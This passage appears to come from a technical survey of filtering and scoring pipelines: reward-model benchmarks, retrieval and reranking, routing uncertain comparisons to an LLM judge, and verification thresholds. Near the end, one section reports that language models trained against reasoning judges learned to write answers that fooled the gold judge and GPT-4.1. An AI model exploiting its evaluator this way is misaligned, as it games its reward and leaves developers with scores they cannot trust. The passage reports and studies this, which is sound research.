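A public benchmark is an easier way to compare scorers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. Across these models, average benchmark scores and average best-of-16 results correlated at 0.87.

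The benchmark is more useful for ruling out weak scorers than for choosing between similar ones. The 113 models covered a wide range of quality, which raises the correlation. Malik and colleagues list eight closely related reward models with benchmark scores from 55.6 to 68.7. Among these, the correlation with best-of-16 results is only about 0.35, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones produced too many correct answers to distinguish the reward models.

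Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Training with a reward model that scored 72.9 on the benchmark raised a language model's average test result only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The first reward model was built on a different model from the one being trained, and Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches greatly reduced the gains. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

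### A poor judge can be a good filter

A scorer can keep a good answer on a shortlist more reliably than it can rank that answer first. Suppose it ranks a good answer above a bad one 80% of the time, and its scores for good and bad answers are normally distributed with equal spread. Given one good answer and four bad ones, it ranks the good one first about 56% of the time, in the top two about 78%, and in the top three about 90%. The drop from 80% to 56% helps explain why the judges in *Time to REFLECT* did worse with four to seven alternatives than with one.

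The two jobs also penalise different errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives the accuracy of best-of-n when a scorer only passes or fails each answer. As n grows, accuracy approaches the share of passing answers that are correct:

p × (1 − β) / (p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α)

Here p is the share of correct answers in the pool, α is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and β is the chance that a correct answer fails. The table compares two hypothetical tests on pools of 100 candidates, of which 5% are correct on average.

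| | Lenient test | Strict test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers that pass | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10% | 0.5% |
| Average number that pass | 14.5 | 2 |
| Accuracy if the test makes the final choice | 34% | 66% |
| Accuracy if a perfect scorer makes the final choice | 99% | 78% |

The strict test is better for judging answers, but the lenient test is a better filter because it never discards a correct one. The lenient test does require more reference calls.

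Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, studied a real filter of the lenient kind. A language model wrote 128 programs for each competition problem, and the filter ran each program on the first ten test cases and discarded any that failed one. This removed 90% to 97% of the programs. A correct program passes every test, so the filter should never discard one, except perhaps for exceeding the three-second time limit.

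Many wrong programs still passed. With two smaller generators and ten randomly chosen tests, the published error rates suggest that 51% to 60% of the survivors were wrong. These are accuracies for choosing among 64 programs:

| Selection method | Correct choice |
| --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 6.3% |
| Ten tests, then the most common survivor | 17.1% |
| Ten tests, then the reward model | 18.1% |
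| All tests | 20.7% |

The reward model added one point to what the ten tests achieved alone. Orlanski and colleagues suggest instead running all the tests on the programs that survive the filter, but they did not try it. Except for any slow programs lost to the time limit, this would match the 20.7%, which is 3.6 points above the ten tests alone, and would run the full tests on only a small fraction of the programs.

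### What to measure for a filter

The most direct test is to measure how often the reward model's top-scoring candidate reaches the shortlist. A developer can run the reward model on every candidate for a random sample of prompts, then record where the cheap scorer ranks the top one. The survival rate for a shortlist of size K is the share of prompts where that rank is K or better, so the same data gives the rate for every shortlist size. With 200 prompts, a survival rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

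A version of the recovery rate shows how much the lost favourites matter:

filter recovery = (winner with the filter − best of K random) / (best of the pool − best of K random)

Each term is an average reference score. In the worked model with a correlation of 0.5, 100 candidates and a shortlist of ten, recovery is (2.24 − 1.54) / (2.51 − 1.54), or 72%. Recovery is 50% when the same scorer picks the final candidate.

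Within-prompt correlation is still useful for a filter, but it has to come from whole pools, because range restriction lowers the correlation among survivors.

A tie affects the shortlist only if it crosses the cutoff. In Gui and colleagues' public data, a typical reward model gave tied scores on 73.2% of prompts, but the tie crossed the top-four cutoff on only 7.0% of prompts. A judge that often gives its top score to several answers can still be a good filter, as long as those answers fit on the shortlist.

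The tail test should cover the whole shortlist. For 32 candidates and K = 4, Gui and colleagues' tail excess equals the shortlist's accuracy minus that of a random selection. The Starling-7B reward model's excess on programming problems was −15.7 points, so its shortlists would contain fewer correct programs than random ones. Eurus-7B's excess was −1.4 points with the top four and +0.3 with the top eight, so it did about as well as random choice at either size.

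Tail excess can still be high when a filter makes its worst mistake, discarding the best candidate. Suppose a pool of 100 answers contains ten good ones and one excellent one, and the cheap scorer ranks the ten good answers at the top and the excellent one last. Tail excess for the top ten is high, and so is the quality of best-of-n. But a shortlist of ten always excludes the excellent answer, and only the survival rate shows this loss.

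## Case: search engines, where the cheap stage can protect the expensive one

Although a filter does harm when it discards a good candidate, it can help by discarding a bad one that the reference scorer would have ranked first. Search engines provide direct evidence of this benefit.

### Retrieval and reranking

In a search engine, the cheap scorer is called a retriever, and it searches the whole collection for the documents that best match the query. Some retrievers score each document by the words it shares with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, an embedding retriever encodes the query and each document separately, so the engine can compute and store the document embeddings in advance. When a query arrives, the engine only has to embed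 it and compare the result with the stored embeddings.

The reference scorer is called a reranker. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one document together and returns a relevance score. Reading them together lets the model relate individual words in the query to those in the document. But the score depends on both texts, so the engine can't compute it before the query arrives, and it must run the model separately on each document.

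Because the reranker uses more information than the first stage, engineers have generally assumed that giving it more documents improves the results, and that the only reason to keep the list short is to save computation.

### What happens as the shortlist grows

In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with three retrievers and five rerankers. They used five academic and three business collections, cut to 10,000 documents where necessary, and reranked up to 5,000 documents per query. Their main measure was recall at ten, the share of relevant documents that reach the final top ten.

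The table shows the average recall at ten, in percent, of the reranker voyage-rerank-1 on the business collections. Reordering ten documents can't change which ten they are, so the first row is also the result without reranking.

| Documents reranked | BM25 | voyage-2 embeddings | text-embedding-3-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51.4 | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| 100 | 69.9 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| 1,000 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
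| 5,000 | 79.6 | 69.4 | 77.0 |

With both embedding retrievers, recall rose and then fell as more documents were reranked, and with 5,000 documents it was lower than without the reranker. The relevant documents were available, since a perfect reranker would have reached 97.0% recall with the top 100 from text-embedding-3-large and 100% with the top 5,000. With BM25, a much weaker retriever, recall kept rising, but the best result with reranking was still below what text-embedding-3-large achieved alone.

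Of the four rerankers tested on the business collections, voyage-rerank-1 did best with 100 documents. Across all 37 combinations of reranker and collection that Jacob and colleagues tested with text-embedding-3-large, reranking 100 documents improved recall in 12, and reranking 5,000 improved it in three, all on a collection of literary quotations. They report that most rerankers helped on most collections when reranking fewer than 100 documents. The abstract of their 2025 revision describes the decline from reranking more documents as gradual.

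Jacob and colleagues also looked at queries for which recall fell as the number of reranked documents rose from 100 to 5,000. One query was a claim about blood lactate in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome. Cohere's reranker put a document about a combined sink and dishwasher in fourth place, although the retriever had ranked it about 4,600th. The relevant document dropped from sixth place to 34th. The dishwasher document carried the title of a paper on cancer in mice, so the collection also contained an error. For a claim about how a molecule binds to a protein, another reranker put a trial of exercise for older people third, although the retriever had ranked it about 3,600th. These examples were picked from failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

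### Why a weaker scorer can protect a stronger one

A reranker that is right about almost every document can still fail when it scores thousands. Suppose it scores one irrelevant document in 1,000 far too high. A collection of 10,000 then contains about ten such documents, and any of them can outrank the right one. If the retriever's errors are unrelated to the reranker's, the retriever's shortlist of 100 will include at least one of the ten only about 10% of the time. But if the retriever overrates the same ten, they all reach the shortlist, and the reranker can still place them above the right document.

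The last row of the table fits this explanation. The 5,000 documents from BM25 included 97.4% of the relevant ones, while the 5,000 from each embedding retriever included all of them. Yet voyage-rerank-1 found more relevant documents when it reranked the BM25 set. BM25 must have left out more of the irrelevant documents that this reranker overrates, perhaps because a score based on shared words makes different mistakes from a neural network.

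Recall was lowest when voyage-rerank-1 was paired with voyage-2, a retriever from the same company, perhaps because the two share errors. A smaller reranker from that company showed the same pattern. The other two rerankers did about equally well with all three retrievers at this depth, so how much a filter protects depends on the pairing of retriever and reranker.

### The best shortlist size when the reranker makes errors

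A simple model shows where the gains should stop. Let S(K) be the chance that a shortlist of K documents contains the one relevant document, and let ε be the chance that the reranker scores any given irrelevant document above it. If these errors are independent, the chance of returning the relevant document is

S(K) × (1 − ε)^(K − 1)

The first factor rises with K because false rejections become rarer. The second falls because the reranker might mistakenly rank any added document first. The table uses as S(K) the recall that a perfect reranker would have reached on the business collections with text-embedding-3-large, and combines it with two invented error rates.

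| Shortlist size K | Relevant document on shortlist | Returned, if ε is 1 in 1,000 | Returned, if ε is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82.5% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 60.7% |

Of these four sizes, 100 is best at both error rates. In general, the next document is worth adding if its chance of being the relevant one exceeds roughly ε × S(K), the chance that it would displace a relevant document already on the shortlist.

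The rule also explains why a weak retriever justifies a longer shortlist. With text-embedding-3-large, going from 100 documents to 1,000 adds only 2.4 percentage points to S(K), so it helps only if the reranker overrates fewer than about one in 37,000 irrelevant documents. With BM25, the same step adds 14.6 points, so it helps even if the reranker overrates up to about one in 5,100.

The formula is for a system that returns a single document. In a top ten, the relevant document stays in the results even if nine overrated documents rank above it, so recall at ten should start to fall later. The formula also uses the same error rate at every depth, which may be wrong if the reranker has had little training on documents from far down the list.

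### Rerankers trained on different candidates

Training a cross-encoder takes a lot of compute because the model processes each pair of query and document separately, so developers show it few irrelevant documents. Jacob and colleagues give the example of mGTE, whose developers trained its retriever with 16,384 irrelevant documents at a time and its reranker with four.

They suspect that developers also choose these few from a retriever's top results. A reranker trained this way learns to tell relevant documents from near misses, which is its task with a short list, but it gets little practice at rejecting unrelated documents. As the shortlist grows, it includes more of these unrelated documents, which the reranker rarely saw in training but the retriever saw often.

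Jacob and colleagues suggest that rerankers may handle near misses better than random documents, and their worst results are consistent with this. On biology questions, text-embedding-3-large alone had a recall of 52.4%, and reranking its top 100 documents with the open model BGE lowered this to 4.1%. They had cut this collection to 10,000 documents by random sampling, which removed many near misses. But the queries were also unusual because they contained reasoning written by a language model, and the rerankers may have handled that badly.

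The evidence for the training explanation is indirect, because several of the rerankers were commercial products with undisclosed training data. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) does cite earlier work showing that rerankers depend on the kind of candidates they were trained on. A direct test would train two copies of a reranker, one only on near misses and the other on a mixture that includes random documents, and compare them as K grows.

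Replacing the retriever can create a mismatch even if K stays the same, because a new retriever returns different near misses. A developer who upgrades the first stage should test the reranker again, and perhaps retrain it on the new shortlists.

### Strong first stages leave less to gain

Retrievers have improved a great deal, which reduces what a reranker can add. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, built five retrievers from recent language models and reranked the top 200 documents from each. They measured nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten and more credit for higher places. These are averages over 13 public collections, on a scale from 0 to 100:

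| Retriever built from | No reranking | mxbai-rerank-large-v2 | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | RankLLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 55.1 |
| OLMo | 59.6 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek | 60.6 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 55.1 |

RankLLaMA, an older reranker with 7 billion parameters, made every result worse. The two newer rerankers added at most 2.2 points, and both lowered the scores of the two strongest retrievers.

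Within each reranker's column, the scores differ by at most 0.5 points, although the retrievers alone differ by 3.1. The final order depends only on the reranker's scores, so the retriever's ranking has no effect after the retriever selects the 200 documents. Combining the two scores, as in the worked model, could keep some of the retriever's advantage and would make it harder for a document the retriever ranked near the bottom to win on one inflated score. Shrestha and colleagues caution that their result covers three rerankers at a single depth.

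Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) kept the reranker fixed and changed the retriever in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* Their reranker compares each document with a reference passage made from the top search results. On a standard set of 54 web queries, it added 19.7 points of nDCG@10 to BM25 but only 1.3 points to E5, a stronger embedding retriever. On a collection of scientific claims, it lowered E5's score by 1.0 point. Their figures imply that E5 alone scored about 71 on the web queries, compared with about 68 for BM25 followed by the reranker, so replacing BM25 with E5 helped more there than adding the reranker.

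Ghosh and Chatterjee also found that a small implementation error can ruin a reranker without any visible failure. One part of the method asks a language model to answer yes or no to whether a document is relevant, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Their first version read the probabilities of the capitalized words "Yes" and "No", and the reranked results scored 24, compared with 51 for BM25. Switching to lowercase raised the score to 55. A developer who never compares the reranked results with the retriever's ranking could miss such a mistake.

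### Longer or shorter shortlists

A longer shortlist reduces false rejections. In Jacob and colleagues' business collections, even the best retriever left 17.5% of the relevant documents out of its top ten and 3% out of its top 100. But documents further down the list are rarely relevant, and each one requires another pass through the reranker, which adds another chance of a large error.

Other tests suggest that the best number of documents to rerank is often in the tens. In MongoDB's test of its own reranker, rerank-2.5, a strong retriever scored 81.58 alone, 83.02 with ten documents reranked and 84.4 with 50, then slightly less with 200. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches claims on social media to scientific papers. It worked best with 50 documents, but the results varied little between 20 and 100. When the results are this close, a developer can save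 computation by reranking fewer documents.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, tested a reranker that reads a whole list of 10 to 50 documents at once and selects a useful subset. When it served a research agent, which searches repeatedly before writing an answer, adding documents stopped helping at about 30. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that a model answered after a single search, adding documents stopped helping at about 40. Liu and colleagues suggest that most relevant documents had already been found and that a very long input made the reranker less accurate. They had trained it on lists of 10 to 40 documents, so unfamiliar length might explain a decline at 50 but not one that began at 30. The agent test had only 200 questions, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

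Reading documents together may still make a reranker less sensitive to the length of the list. Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 20 documents at a time, starting at the bottom of the retriever's list and moving up ten places after each sort. GPT-4o-mini gave better results than the cross-encoders, and its results held up better as the list grew to 1,000 documents.

The procedure probably gives some of this protection. To get from the bottom of a list of 1,000 into the top ten, a document has to finish in the upper half of 99 consecutive sorts, so one random error isn't enough to put it there. The system also kept the retriever's order when the model's output was unusable. This happened in up to about 10% of calls on most collections, nearly always because the model judged none of the 20 documents relevant.

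Merging the results of two retrievers can also reduce false rejections. Chauhan and Agarwal combined BM25 with embeddings on seven collections. On at most 7% of queries, BM25 had a relevant document in its top ten when the embeddings did not, so merging had few misses to correct. After a cross-encoder reranked the top 30, the merged list and the embedding list differed by at most 1.1 points of nDCG@10, except on collections where the two retrievers were about equally good. Merging is therefore most useful when neither retriever is clearly better.

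The choice of K can also change which reranker looks best. On a collection of scientific papers, with text-embedding-3-large as the retriever, voyage-rerank-1 had a recall of 48.9% when reranking 100 documents, and its smaller version had 46.9%. With 5,000 documents, their recall fell to 18.3% and 38.3%, respectively. A developer should therefore compare rerankers at the value of K that the system will use, and test several values before choosing one.

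### What carries over to reward models

A filter should also protect reward models, because the protection depends only on rare, large errors that the two scorers don't share. In the earlier example, an otherwise perfect scorer added 10 to the score of one answer in 1,000, and the answers it picked from pools of 1,000 had an average quality of only 1.37. Suppose a cheap scorer that has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and doesn't respond to the flaw first narrows the pool. The winner's average quality is then about 2.7 with a shortlist of 10, 2.9 with 50 or 100, and 2.7 with 200. At 50 or 100, this mediocre filter more than doubles the average quality and removes at least 90% of the calls to the expensive scorer.

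If the cheap scorer also gives every flawed answer a top score, a shortlist of 100 returns about 1.3, slightly worse than using no filter. A small reward model trained to imitate the large one is therefore a poor choice of filter. A retriever and a reranker with similar architectures can still make different errors because they learned from different data. Training the cheap scorer on separate comparisons, or filtering with a test unrelated to style, may have a similar effect.

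The benefit may be smaller for best-of-n, which often uses a few dozen answers, while a search engine chooses from thousands or millions of documents. A pool of 32 answers rarely contains a one-in-1,000 flaw, so the first stage has few such flaws to filter out and there is more reason to keep a long shortlist. Gui and colleagues also saw no clear decline up to 256 answers in mathematics when the reward models received the question. The failures of rerankers are a reason to test a reward model on large pools, but they are not evidence that it will fail there.

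The candidates also differ. Nearly every document in a collection is irrelevant to a given query, whereas the answers in a pool all respond to the same prompt and many may be acceptable. False rejections and inflated scores therefore often do less harm in answer selection. Search can also save computation by embedding documents once and reusing the embeddings for every query. But each answer is new, so the cheap scorer has to process all of them.

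A reranker trained on filtered candidates has to score unfamiliar ones when the filter is loosened. A reward model may have the opposite problem, because it usually learns from ordinary pairs of answers, often including pairs in which one is plainly worse. A strict filter removes the plainly bad answers, so the reward model has to choose among answers of similar quality, on which it may have had less training. Its developer could add comparisons between shortlisted answers to the training data, but should keep some ordinary pairs so that the model can still reject a bad answer that gets through the filter.

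## Case: sending only uncertain comparisons to a strong judge during training

A shortlist gives the reference scorer the candidates that the cheap scorer rates highest. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fast reward model to compare answers and sends a comparison to an LLM judge only when the reward model was trained on too little similar data. The scores are used to train a language model, not to pick an answer for a user.

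### Why the judge cannot score everything

In online reinforcement learning, the language model is updated using the scores from one batch of answers before it writes the next, so slow scoring slows training. Xu and colleagues used 256 prompts per batch with four answers each, which gives six pairs per prompt, or 1,536 comparisons per batch. Their judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accepted 200 requests a minute. Judging every pair would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch and almost ten hours over all 76 batches.

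That limit came from their hosting arrangement, but reasoning judges are slow in any case. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge with or without written reasoning. A verdict took 27 seconds with reasoning and 0.12 seconds without it. More hardware shortens the wait but adds expense. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four eight-GPU machines to train a language model and another four to host its judge.

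### Measuring distance from the training data

The fast reward model takes a prompt with two answers and estimates the difference in their rewards. An ordinary reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt, and working with differences avoids this problem.

The uncertainty estimate uses a method called a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process:

1. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 6,766 human comparisons, turns the prompt and both answers into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
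2. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input. This should help to preserve distances, so that text unlike the training data gets an embedding far from the training embeddings.
3. A fixed random transformation turns the embedding into 4,096 features, φ. A weighted sum of these gives the raw reward difference, g. This step approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its training examples.
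4. After training, one more pass over the training data produces a matrix, C, which is small in directions that many training pairs cover and large in directions that few cover.
5. For a new pair, the uncertainty is u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀCφ), and the final estimate of the reward difference is g/u.

In a simple example with one feature that always equals 1 and training pairs whose two answers get equal scores from the reward model, u is 1.41 with 40 pairs and 1.02 with 1,000. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds between 1.20 and 1.45. Dividing by u shrinks an uncertain estimate but never changes which answer scores higher.

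*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) calls for both an output layer that measures distance and hidden layers that preserve it. Xu and colleagues normalised only one linear layer, in the last block of the network. Earlier layers can therefore still map an unfamiliar answer to an embedding close to those of familiar answers.

### Lack of knowledge and close calls

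A reward model can be unsure about a pair for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, so that people disagree about them and g is close to 0. More training data would not remove this uncertainty, called aleatoric. Or the pair may be unlike the training data, in which case u is high whatever the value of g. More data would reduce this uncertainty, called epistemic.

Xu and colleagues call the judge only when u is high. A judge cannot settle a comparison on which people are split, and forcing a verdict could do harm because it would strongly favour one of two equally good answers. A difference near 0 hardly affects training.

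*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested the same distinction for human experts who check an LLM judge. With the same number of expert labels, choosing items by the judge's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did as well.

In practice, a difference near 0 may also mean that the reward model cannot tell a correct proof from a wrong one, and a judge could help a great deal there. Wu and colleagues use closeness as one of two conditions: their model reasons in writing when its probabilities for the two verdicts are close and it also gives noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens. This matched the average accuracy of always reasoning (84.3% against 84.2%) with 22.5% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues compared their trigger only with random routing, so their results do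 not show that it works better than closeness.

### How a verdict enters training

For answers i and j to the same prompt, the routing rule is

difference(i, j) = g/u, if u is at or below the threshold

difference(i, j) = +2, 0 or −2, if u is above it

where the judge's verdict gives +2 if i is better, 0 for a tie and −2 if j is better. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that i is better.

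The training method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The result is the answer's advantage, which is also the average of its pairwise differences:

advantage(i) = average of difference(i, j) over the other answers j

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the fast model puts answer A ahead of B by 0.9 and of C by 0.6, and behind D by 0.3. A's advantage is the mean of these margins, 0.4. If the judge then compares A with D and picks D, the −0.3 becomes −2 and A's advantage drops to −0.17, so training makes A less likely instead of more likely.

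### Accuracy for the same number of judge calls

Xu and colleagues tested the router on two benchmarks of answer pairs. RM-Bench is the harder one because the worse answer often has a more attractive style. Random routing sends the same number of pairs to the judge but ignores u.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
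| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the largest partial budgets, uncertainty routing captured 86% of the judge's possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which reduces uncertainty routing's lead over random routing but doesn't eliminate it. On RewardBench, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, and random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

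Much of the benefit of selecting comparisons by uncertainty may come from recognising their subject. On RM-Bench, the judge was far more accurate than the reward model at mathematics (95.7% against 59.5%) and code (87.8% against 54.2%), but barely better at safety. If every comparison counts equally, sending only the mathematics pairs to the judge would have used 40% of the calls and raised accuracy by about 14 points, compared with 44% of the calls and about 15 points for the uncertainty threshold. A rule based on subject is simpler, but it requires the developer to find out beforehand where the reward model is weak, which the uncertainty estimate does not.

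A better fast model can also remove much of the need for a judge. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench without any judge calls, slightly above the routed system's best results. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of comparisons, whereas Xu and colleagues used fewer than 7,000.

### Effect on the trained model

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

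| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Fast reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty routing | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty routing | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
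| Random routing | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the fast reward model. The judge added at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals extend about two points either way. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at every budget on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is encouraging. But random routing at the smallest budget did worse on Arena-Hard than no judge at all, so differences of this size can probably arise by chance. No run had the judge compare every pair, so the gain from doing that is unknown.

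### Confident errors

The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't catch familiar-looking answers that the reward model overrates. Their u is low, so the scheme never sends them to the judge, however large the estimated difference.

The reward model was often wrong despite low uncertainty on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer. Alone, it was right on 44.9% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 65.3%, but the judge alone reached 78.9%. On at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, or more than 500, the reward model must have been wrong and the judge right while the uncertainty u stayed below the threshold for using the judge. On the easy pairs, routing was within half a percentage point of the judge's accuracy.

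RewardBench's safety pairs may show the same problem. At the largest partial budget, uncertainty routing was right on 90.0% of them and random routing on 91.6%, but that gap is only about a dozen pairs and could be chance. Xu and colleagues report correlations between u and accuracy of only −0.21 and −0.23 across the two full benchmarks.

This happens because u depends on how much similar training data there was, not on whether the labels in that data were right. If the labellers tended to favour long, polished answers, thousands of examples train the reward model to do the same, and those examples also lower u for such answers. The estimate is therefore least able to detect biases that are common in the training data.

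*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the method also does not capture disagreement between different networks that fit the same training data. For example, one network might have learned to rank by correctness and another by polish. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) likewise notes that the method ignores uncertainty about the network's weights.

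Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement would cover some of this but take more compute. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also found that different reward models tend to associate the same features with high reward, so they can all be wrong together. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), disagreement among reward models predicted errors only moderately well. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and counted confident false predictions, where the model scores the wrong answer higher and the two answers' confidence intervals do not overlap. None of the four was consistently best, and larger models were more overconfident.

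Wu and colleagues counted confident errors directly, and their result looks much better. Written reasoning could correct 1,523 of the fast verdicts in their tests, and their router escalated 1,459 of them (95.8%). To do so, it escalated 61% of all comparisons, several times the share that Xu and colleagues sent to the judge in training. The fast verdicts it did not escalate included 214 errors, and written reasoning would also have been wrong on 150 of those.

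Reinforcement learning can make confident errors more common. The judge can correct overrated answers only where u is high, so training keeps rewarding the ones that look familiar, and the language model learns to write more of them. If the model instead drifts towards unfamiliar text, u should rise and the judge should be called more often, which is a strength of the scheme. Xu and colleagues report how many calls each run made, but not whether the rate changed during training.

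They suggest adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data. This would fill gaps in its coverage, but the added data, like a filter's log, would omit the model's confident errors unless the judge also compared some low-uncertainty pairs.

### When the judge is wrong

Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge's verdicts are reliable, and they count every clear verdict as a score difference of +2 or −2. A difference of that size implies an 88% chance that the verdict is right, which happens to match the average accuracy of the judge, DeepSeek-R1, on RM-Bench. But the judge was right on 95.7% of the mathematics pairs and only 76.8% of the chat pairs. Calibrated differences would be about 3.1 and 1.2, so the fixed value gives too little weight to verdicts on mathematics and too much to those on chat.

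More reasoning does not always give a better verdict. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained judged 25.7% of pairs correctly only when it wrote out its reasoning, and 18.1% correctly only when it did not. Escalating only some comparisons can therefore be more accurate than using either judge for all of them. On RewardBench's chat pairs, the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 were each right about 96% of the time, and sending only the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 reached 98.3%.

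A greater danger is that the language model learns to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues observed this in an experiment modelled on that of Gao and colleagues, with the large model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. After fine-tuning, small judges with and without written reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set. But training against the judges without reasoning led to ordinary overoptimisation, while models trained against the reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold judge.

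Those high scores were misleading. The trained models had learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge, and these answers also fooled GPT-4.1. One 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, ahead of far stronger models. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, whereas Xu and colleagues stopped after 76 batches, which left much less time for a model to learn such a trick. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade Arena-Hard, so scores on that benchmark might not have revealed the problem in a longer run.

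## Case: thresholds and random checks that bound the filter's errors

The routing scheme in the previous case never sends a familiar-looking comparison to the judge, so its confident errors go undetected. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, also checks a small random share of its confident decisions. These checks let the researchers prove limits on how often the algorithm wrongly accepts or rejects an answer.

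### Three error and cost rates

The algorithm handles a stream of answers one at a time. A cheap scorer gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The algorithm then accepts the answer, rejects it, or pays for a strong check, which returns a verdict of right or wrong. Kiyani and colleagues track three rates:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the algorithm accepts without a strong check.
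- The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects without a strong check.
- The strong-check rate is the share of all answers that get a strong check.

A low false acceptance rate does not guarantee that most accepted answers are right. Suppose the filter accepts 15% of wrong answers. If 90% of the answers in the stream are right, the accepted wrong answers make up only 1.5% of the stream. If 10% are right, the accepted wrong answers make up 13.5%, more than all the right answers together.

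### Deriving the two thresholds

The best accept and reject thresholds for a calibrated scorer are those that minimise this cost:

cost = strong-check rate + λ₁ × false acceptance rate + λ₂ × false rejection rate

The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ express how bad each kind of error is compared with the cost of a strong check. With a calibrated scorer, an answer with score w is right with probability w. If p is the share of all answers that are right, each action has this expected cost:

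- strong check: 1
- accept: λ₁ × (1 − w) / (1 − p)
- reject: λ₂ × w / p

Dividing by 1 − p turns a share of all answers into a share of the wrong ones, and dividing by p turns it into a share of the right ones. Rejecting an answer adds less to the loss than checking it when w is below p/λ₂, and accepting it adds less than checking it when w is above 1 − (1 − p)/λ₁.

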